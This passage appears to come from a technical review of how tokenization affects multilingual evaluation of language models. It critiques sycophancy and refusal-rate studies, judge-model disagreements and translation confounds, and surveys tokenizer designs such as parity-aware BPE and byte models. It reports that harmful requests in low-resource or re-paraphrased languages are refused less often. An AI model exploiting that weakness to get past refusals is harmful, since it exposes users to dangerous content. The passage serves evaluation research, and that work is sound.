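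Token counts from Serval's audit also fit poorly with the claim that fertility drives sycophancy. Khmer's token premium is less than a third as high with Gemma 3 as with Llama 3, so if the claim were true, Gemma should lose less than Llama in languages like Khmer. But the gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages is larger for Gemma (13.1 points) than for Llama (11.1). Khmer is only one of the five languages, and the models differ in other ways, but testing the claim requires comparisons like this.

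The fertility figures are doubtful for three of the five zero-shot languages: Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Shah and colleagues count the text between two spaces as one word, but in these languages it can be a whole phrase, so the measured fertility is too high.

They also ran a regression without fertility. Adding language family and script to resource level explained more of the variation for every model, which they link to fragmentation. But the regression has a separate coefficient for each of the 10 families and 18 scripts, and there are only 38 languages, so random labels would on average explain about two-thirds of the variation that resource level leaves unexplained. The real labels explained between 42% and 67% of it.

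### How averaging can reverse a preference

The sycophancy score may also depend directly on tokenization. Shah and colleagues score each answer by its average log-probability per token, which is token NLL with the sign reversed, and count the answer with the higher score as the model's preference. In this invented example, the model gives each answer the same total log-probability under two tokenizers:

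| | Total | Average, coarser tokens | Average, finer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing answer | −12 | −12 ÷ 4 = −3.0 | −12 ÷ 8 = −1.5 |
| Agreeing answer | −15 | −15 ÷ 6 = −2.5 | −15 ÷ 9 ≈ −1.7 |
| Preferred answer | disagreeing | agreeing | disagreeing |

With the coarser tokens, the model counts as sycophantic. With the finer ones it doesn't, although the probability of each answer is the same.

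Splitting both answers into three times as many tokens would not change the result. The preference flips only when the ratio between their token counts changes, here from 1.5 to 1.125. High fertility therefore doesn't bias the score by itself, but it can if it increases the token count of one kind of answer by a larger factor than the other.

An agreeing answer often repeats the user's words, which a model can easily predict because it has just read them. If the tokenizer cuts those words into many pieces, each piece adds an easily predicted token and improves the answer's per-token average. Agreeing answers could therefore look systematically better in languages whose words are split into more tokens, even if the model were no more inclined to agree. Shah and colleagues did not test this.

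Comparing totals would avoid dividing by token count, but totals favor shorter answers. A better test would score the same two answers twice, once after the user states an opinion and once after the user states the opposite opinion. The tokens in the answers would be the same both times, so a change in the gap between their totals would come from the user's opinion.

This would also help to separate sycophancy from incomprehension. A model that understood nothing would have no basis for preferring either position, so its sycophancy rate might be near 50%. Most rates in the zero-shot languages are within 11 points of 50%. Some models favor the agreeing answer in more than 70% of safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao, but a model could do this without understanding the prompt if it consistently preferred one kind of answer for its wording or length.

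The gap between languages was about as large for harmless topics as for dangerous ones (18.2 and 19.8 points in Qwen). Shah and colleagues see this as a failure to protect users where it matters most, but a general loss of comprehension or a flaw in the score would produce the same pattern.

### Translation errors

Most of these studies use machine translations of English requests, and translations tend to be worse in the languages with the longest token sequences. A model may safely answer a request that has lost its harmful meaning in translation, or deflect one that is garbled. Both responses lower the refusal rate and could be mistaken for an effect of fragmentation.

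To check their translations, Aziz and colleagues translated the requests back into English and scored their similarity to the originals out of 100. Harmful requests scored 96.2 in French and 88.1 in Khmer, the lowest score. But Sinhala scored higher than Chinese (94.5 versus 93.6), even though Qwen refused 41% of harmful requests in Sinhala and 81% in Chinese. Translation quality, as measured this way, therefore can't explain the whole gap in refusal rates. But the check can't detect unnatural phrasing, because a translation system may translate its own odd wording back into English correctly.

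Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model refuses. Ifebi and colleagues put some requests through an additional round of machine translation, which kept the language the same but slightly changed the phrasing. For Hindi, the share of these requests that Llama failed to refuse rose from 15% to 48%. The tokenizer was the same, and the number of tokens probably changed little. A difference of this size between two languages could therefore come from the translations alone.

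In the sycophancy study, the translation system also varied with resource level. The NLLB system translated the prompts for 11 of the 14 low-resource languages and none of the high-resource ones. Two speakers per language checked translations, and their ratings agreed 90% of the time, but this figure doesn't indicate how many translations they found accurate.

### Judge errors

A judge model can create a gap between languages or hide one. Aziz and colleagues had two guard models, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, label the same answers that GPT-4o mini had judged. For Llama's answers to harmful requests, the refusal rates were:

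| Judge | English | Korean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92.7% | 50.5% | 42.2 points |
| Qwen3Guard | 93.0% | 57.5% | 35.5 points |
| PolyGuard | 97.2% | 95.6% | 1.6 points |

The gap almost disappears when PolyGuard is the judge. The refusal rate for harmless Korean requests was only one point higher under PolyGuard than under GPT-4o mini, so PolyGuard was not simply labeling every answer a refusal. Without human labels for these answers, we can't tell which judge is right, so the Korean result can't support any claim about tokenization.

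The evidence for a gap in the least-resourced languages is stronger. Qwen3Guard supports four of them, and the average refusal rates it measured for harmful requests were within four points of GPT-4o mini's measurements for all three models. People also checked 600 answers in the six languages, using machine translations into English, and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 92.5%. They labeled 127 of the answers as refusals, while GPT-4o mini labeled 146, so the true refusal rates in these languages may be even lower.

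Estimates of the size of the gap still vary between judges. Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma failed to refuse 33% of a set of harmful Yoruba requests. For the same set, Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English, used a different judge, WildGuard, and found that Gemma complied with 57%.

Akinode and colleagues found much lower agreement when native speakers labeled the original answers and deflection was a separate category. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of speakers on 80% of answers in Swahili, 70% in Hausa and 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, also agreed with people least often in Amharic, at 63% and 60%. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar drop for Bengali and Odia when judges rate single answers instead of comparing two.

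Judge models may have trouble with the same finely split text as the language models they assess. Their errors can make a model look safer than it is, for example by counting Amharic deflections as refusals, or more dangerous, by counting refusals as harmful answers. *IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark for 12 South Asian languages, avoids this problem by scoring answers without a judge model. If a study needs a judge, human labels for a sample of answers in every language would show which kind of error it makes more often.

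## Changing the tokenizer so that languages get equal treatment

Developers can build a tokenizer that gives translations similar numbers of tokens, instead of correcting each measurement. Proposals range from a new rule for choosing merges to models with no learned vocabulary.

### Merges for the worst-off language

Ordinary byte-pair encoding (BPE) merges the most frequent pair in the whole training text, so languages with more text get more of the vocabulary. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed this rule. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

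1. Tokenize a small set of parallel sentences with the merges learned so far, and find the language that needs the most tokens.
2. Count adjacent pairs in that language's training text only, and merge the most frequent pair.
3. Apply the new merge to the text in every language.

Only the first step needs parallel text, and the finished tokenizer works like any other BPE tokenizer.

The toy training text from the first section had "cat" five times, "hat" three times, and "paka" and "kofia" once each, and the tokenizer could make three merges. Suppose the parallel set is "cat hat" and its translation "paka kofia". Split into letters, English takes six tokens and Swahili nine, so Swahili gets the first merge. Each of its letter pairs occurs once. If ties go to the earliest pair, the algorithm merges p+a into "pa", leaving Swahili with eight tokens. Swahili still takes more tokens than English,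 so the second merge joins pa+k into "pak", leaving seven. The third merge completes "paka", and both languages now take six tokens.

| | English | Swahili | Token premium | Parallel set | Whole training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 11 | 17 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 12 | 30 |

The new rule adds only one token to the parallel set, but it nearly doubles the length of the training text, which is mostly English.

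Real vocabularies have room for far more merges, so the loss of compression is smaller. Foroutan and colleagues built tokenizers with 128,000 tokens for 30 languages. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens and approaches 1 when one language needs nearly all of them. Their method lowered the coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007 and hardly changed overall compression of the parallel test set. But that test set gives every language equal weight. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to training text in which 90% of the sentences were English, and it produced 82 billion tokens, compared with 72 billion for ordinary BPE.

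The algorithm can also get stuck on one language, because merges can't cross the chunk boundaries set by pre-tokenization, and a language may remain the worst off however many merges it gets. This would probably happen to Nepali under the rule that splits words at vowel signs. One variant therefore skips any language that has had more than twice its equal share of the last 100 merges. Another uses ordinary merges for the first half of the vocabulary and parity-aware merges for the second, and had a Gini coefficient of 0.015. A third uses a target compression rate for each language instead of parallel text, but its coefficient was worse, at 0.040.

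### A gap that grows with the vocabulary

Lee and colleagues compared tokenizers for English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia. As they raised the parity-aware vocabulary from 45,000 to 135,000 tokens, the gap in token counts between English and the other languages widened by 36%. The average premiums on a separate test set moved the same way:

| Average token premium | 45,000 | 90,000 | 135,000 |
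|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 1.93 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The rule helps the worst-off language but doesn't limit gains for the best-off one. Merges chosen for Indonesian, Malay or Tagalog can also reduce the number of tokens in English text, because all four languages use Latin letters. That probably explains at least part of English's gain.

The 36% growth was in a small gap, and the parity-aware premium stayed well below the ordinary one at every size. But calling a tokenizer "parity-aware" doesn't guarantee a particular premium, so researchers need to measure each tokenizer's premium.

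### Accuracy with more equal token counts

To check whether parity harms performance, Foroutan and colleagues trained language models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks covering 22 languages. The half-and-half variant scored higher than ordinary BPE in 14 languages, lower in six and the same in two. The average change was +0.2 points, while the standard errors for individual languages ranged from 1.6 to 5.4 points.

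They conclude that there is no evidence of systematic harm. There is no clear evidence of a benefit either. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points in Farsi and 1.4 in Bengali but rose by 1.9 in German and 1.1 in English, so the gains did not favor the languages that tokenizers usually fragment. In Bengali and Tamil, all the models scored close to chance, which makes an effect hard to detect. They did not test the fairest tokenizer (Gini coefficient 0.007) in this way.

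Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on identical text, and the parity-aware model scored slightly below the ordinary one on all six classification benchmarks and in both directions of translation. The gap was 0.2 percentage points on an inference test (40.4% versus 40.6%) and 2.3 points on questions about cause and effect (58.7% versus 61.0%).

A shortage of text is one likely reason. The models' training set had about 90 million English sentences but only 10,000 in Lao, and longer Lao tokens can't help much if they rarely appear in training. Meister and colleagues suspected the same problem when extra Tamil tokens made their models' predictions worse. Meanwhile, English lost some of its share of the vocabulary.

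### A different vocabulary size for each language

Arnett and colleagues tried several changes to their single-language tokenizers, but only fitting the vocabulary size to each language and allowing merges across spaces substantially reduced the differences between languages.

For each language, they drew a curve relating token count to vocabulary size and read off the vocabulary size at which the test sentences would take 56,000 tokens. If each doubling of the vocabulary lowered the count by 10%, a language that needs 70,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,768 would need a vocabulary of about 142,000 to reach the target. A language that needs 50,000 tokens at the same starting size would get a vocabulary of about 16,000, so part of the equality would come from splitting its text into more tokens.

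Allowing merges across spaces reduces the advantage of languages that use few spaces, though the proportion of spaces still predicted token counts at most vocabulary sizes. Arnett and colleagues estimate that combining these merges with fitted vocabulary sizes would further reduce the differences between languages, but they did not train tokenizers that combine the two.

Tokens that span a space, such as "of the", create a new problem for attribution. Researchers can add up the scores of a word's pieces, but they can't divide a single token's score between the two words it covers.

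### Aligned vocabularies

A tokenizer can also give a word and its translation the same entry in the vocabulary. Al Kautsar and Koto started from an English vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and kept only the whole words, about two-thirds of the total. They machine-translated these words into each target language and filled the remaining entries with tokens from a tokenizer trained on that language. In the finished vocabularies, 61% of tokens shared an entry with their translation, as "eat" does with the Hausa "ci". A second embedding indicates the language of the input.

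The method lowered fertility in all 13 languages, but it did not consistently make token counts more equal. The gap with Hausa shrank for six languages, including Amharic and Tigrinya, and grew for the other six, including Swahili and Javanese.

Aligned vocabularies also complicate research on shared concepts. If "eat" and "ci" enter the model as nearly the same vector, similar activations in later layers result partly from the design. Researchers would have to test words outside the aligned list to find out which words the model learned to connect on its own. Word-for-word alignment also forces a single translation on words with several meanings, such as the French "femme", which can mean "woman" or "wife".

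### A separate tokenizer for each language

In *MoTo*, Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) trained 21 BPE tokenizers, one per language, each with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and a splitting rule suited to its language. The French tokenizer keeps "l'école" ("the school") as one token, while the English one splits it at the apostrophe. They then pooled the vocabularies and merged identical strings, which reduced the total from 168,000 entries to 119,716. Each text goes through the tokenizer for its language.

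A model with about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings, did better with MoTo than with Llama 3's tokenizer in 18 of the 21 languages. On English benchmarks the two tokenizers gave similar results, with MoTo 0.5 points higher and a standard error of 0.4. Using separate tokenizers doesn't explain all of the improvement, because ordinary BPE tokenizers trained on many languages together also beat Llama's in most languages. The models also trained on the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of text, so models whose tokenizers produced shorter sequences saw more content. Altıntaş and Raffel trained only one model per setting.

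They report that MoTo made token counts more equal for all 20 languages other than English. But Arnett and colleagues' results suggest that giving every language an equal vocabulary of 8,000 tokens would still leave token counts unequal.

The model's accuracy depends on choosing the right tokenizer. Assigning each training text to a random tokenizer lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on average and by 12.9 points in Farsi. On Chinese test questions with some English mixed in, the trained model scored 85% with the Chinese tokenizer but 43% with the English one. It also scored 85% when automatic language identification chose the tokenizer.

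With this design, a string can have more than one canonical tokenization. If the software misidentifies the language of a request, which is most likely with short texts, it can split the request into different tokens. Safety tests of such a model should therefore include requests with the wrong language label.

### Bytes and patches

Byte-level models read UTF-8 bytes directly, so their token premium equals the byte premium. For the greeting in the first section, switching from OpenAI's current tokenizer to bytes would raise the Hindi premium from 1.29 to 2.67. A language such as Santali, whose premium with that tokenizer is 13.7, should get a lower one. Removing the learned vocabulary makes treatment more equal only for languages whose premium with the old tokenizer exceeded their byte premium.

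Lee and colleagues tested two designs that change the units:

- Morphology-driven byte encoding (MYTE) replaces UTF-8 with codes for morphemes and allots 4,096 of them to each language.
- The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) groups bytes into patches. A small network predicts each next byte, and a new patch starts where the prediction is uncertain. The main model then runs once per patch.

The table compares them with the two BPE models. Premiums and training lengths count patches for BLT.

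| | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token premium | 1.73 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 2.87 |
| Training text (billions of tokens) | 72 | 82 | 269 | 42 |
| Training time (hours) | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
| English sentence completion (chance 25%) | 54.4% | 53.2% | 44.5% | 44.8% |
| Multilingual inference (chance 33%) | 40.6% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 36.3% |
| Multilingual story endings (chance 50%) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 50.6% | 56.5% |
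| Translation from English (BLEU, 0–100) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |

BLT has no fixed vocabulary, yet it treats the languages least equally. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the training of the small network that divides text into patches. If that network was trained on little Khmer, it will predict most Khmer bytes with low confidence and start new patches often, so the shortage of training text affects the patch boundaries instead of the vocabulary. MYTE has nearly equal counts across languages and did best in translation and inference, but it took more than four times as long to train as ordinary BPE and performed at chance on story endings.

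Ordinary byte-level models have become stronger. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that these models predict text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. The largest gains were in tasks that involve letters. On a test of spelling and word manipulation, the billion-parameter byte model scored 99.6% and the subword model 76.4%.

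Much of a byte model's advantage in prediction comes from extra computation, because it takes more steps to read the same text. Running a subword model's layers four times removed most of the gap. A language with a high token premium also gets more computation per sentence, which may partly offset the disadvantages of longer sequences.

*When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that length alone is harmful. Jang, Arnett and Blevins trained small single-language models on the same text in different encodings, which ranged from one unit or fewer per character to as many as eight. In Chinese and Korean, shorter encodings gave better predictions, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.69 between sequence length and loss. In Tamil and Georgian, length and loss were not significantly related, although the longest sequences were about eight and seven times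 as long as the shortest. With only seven or eight encodings per language, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Jang and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much meaning a character carries. A Chinese character usually stands for a morpheme and a Korean one for a syllable, while a Georgian letter alone carries little information. The best Korean encoding wrote each syllable as three meaningful parts, so it was not the shortest. The results show that the same increase in length can be harmful in one language and nearly harmless in another, but they may not apply to longer tokens, because most of these encodings split single characters.

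Reading bytes doesn't remove segmentation from the model either. When Wang and colleagues had a byte model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed, its middle layers repeatedly attended to a few positions near the ends of the words. The model had evidently learned to collect information about each word at these positions. An interpretability researcher would have to find them in every language, and they may be less clear in languages with little training text.

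### What equal token counts would make fair

Equal token counts would remove one distortion from scores that divide by the number of tokens. If a sentence and its translation both take 20 tokens, perplexity ranks them in the same order as sentence NLL, the total negative log-likelihood. Comparing them by perplexity then relies on the same assumption as comparing them by sentence NLL, that translations should need the same number of bits. A token limit would also cut off about the same share of the content in both languages, and an average over tokens would give a text's content similar weight in each.

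These benefits hold only on average, for text like the parallel sentences used to measure parity. Slang, misspellings and threats may still take more tokens in one language than in another. An English sentence and its translation can also have 20 tokens each but divide them differently among their words. If the decisive word takes one token in English and six in the translation, token-level attribution scores have the same problem as before.

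Equal token counts don't align positions for activation patching. In the toy example, both languages take six tokens, but "cat" has three and "paka" has one, so the first word ends at position 3 in English and position 1 in Swahili. Even a tokenizer with one token per word would leave differences in word order.

Equal token counts also don't make the tokens equally meaningful. Foroutan and colleagues measured how often token boundaries matched morpheme boundaries. The Gini coefficient fell by 89%, but precision on this test rose only from 0.537 to 0.539, and recall from 0.659 to 0.671. The amount of training text also remains as unequal across languages as before.

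### Measuring a different model

A language model has one embedding for each entry in its vocabulary, so developers who change the tokenizer have to train new embeddings and usually adjust the rest of the network, or train a new model from the beginning. That is practical for a company planning its next model, but not for an evaluator who wants to know whether a released chatbot refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Khmer as in English.

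Suppose the evaluator retrains an open model with a parity-aware tokenizer and finds a smaller gap in refusal rates between languages. The new model has different weights, may have seen a different amount of text, and needs its own safety training. If the training was otherwise the same, the result is evidence that tokenization contributes to such gaps. But it doesn't measure the gap in the released model, which uses the old tokenizer.

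No study has yet shown whether more equal token counts would make refusals more equal. Lee and colleagues' models had no safety training, and Altıntaş and Raffel tested only base models.
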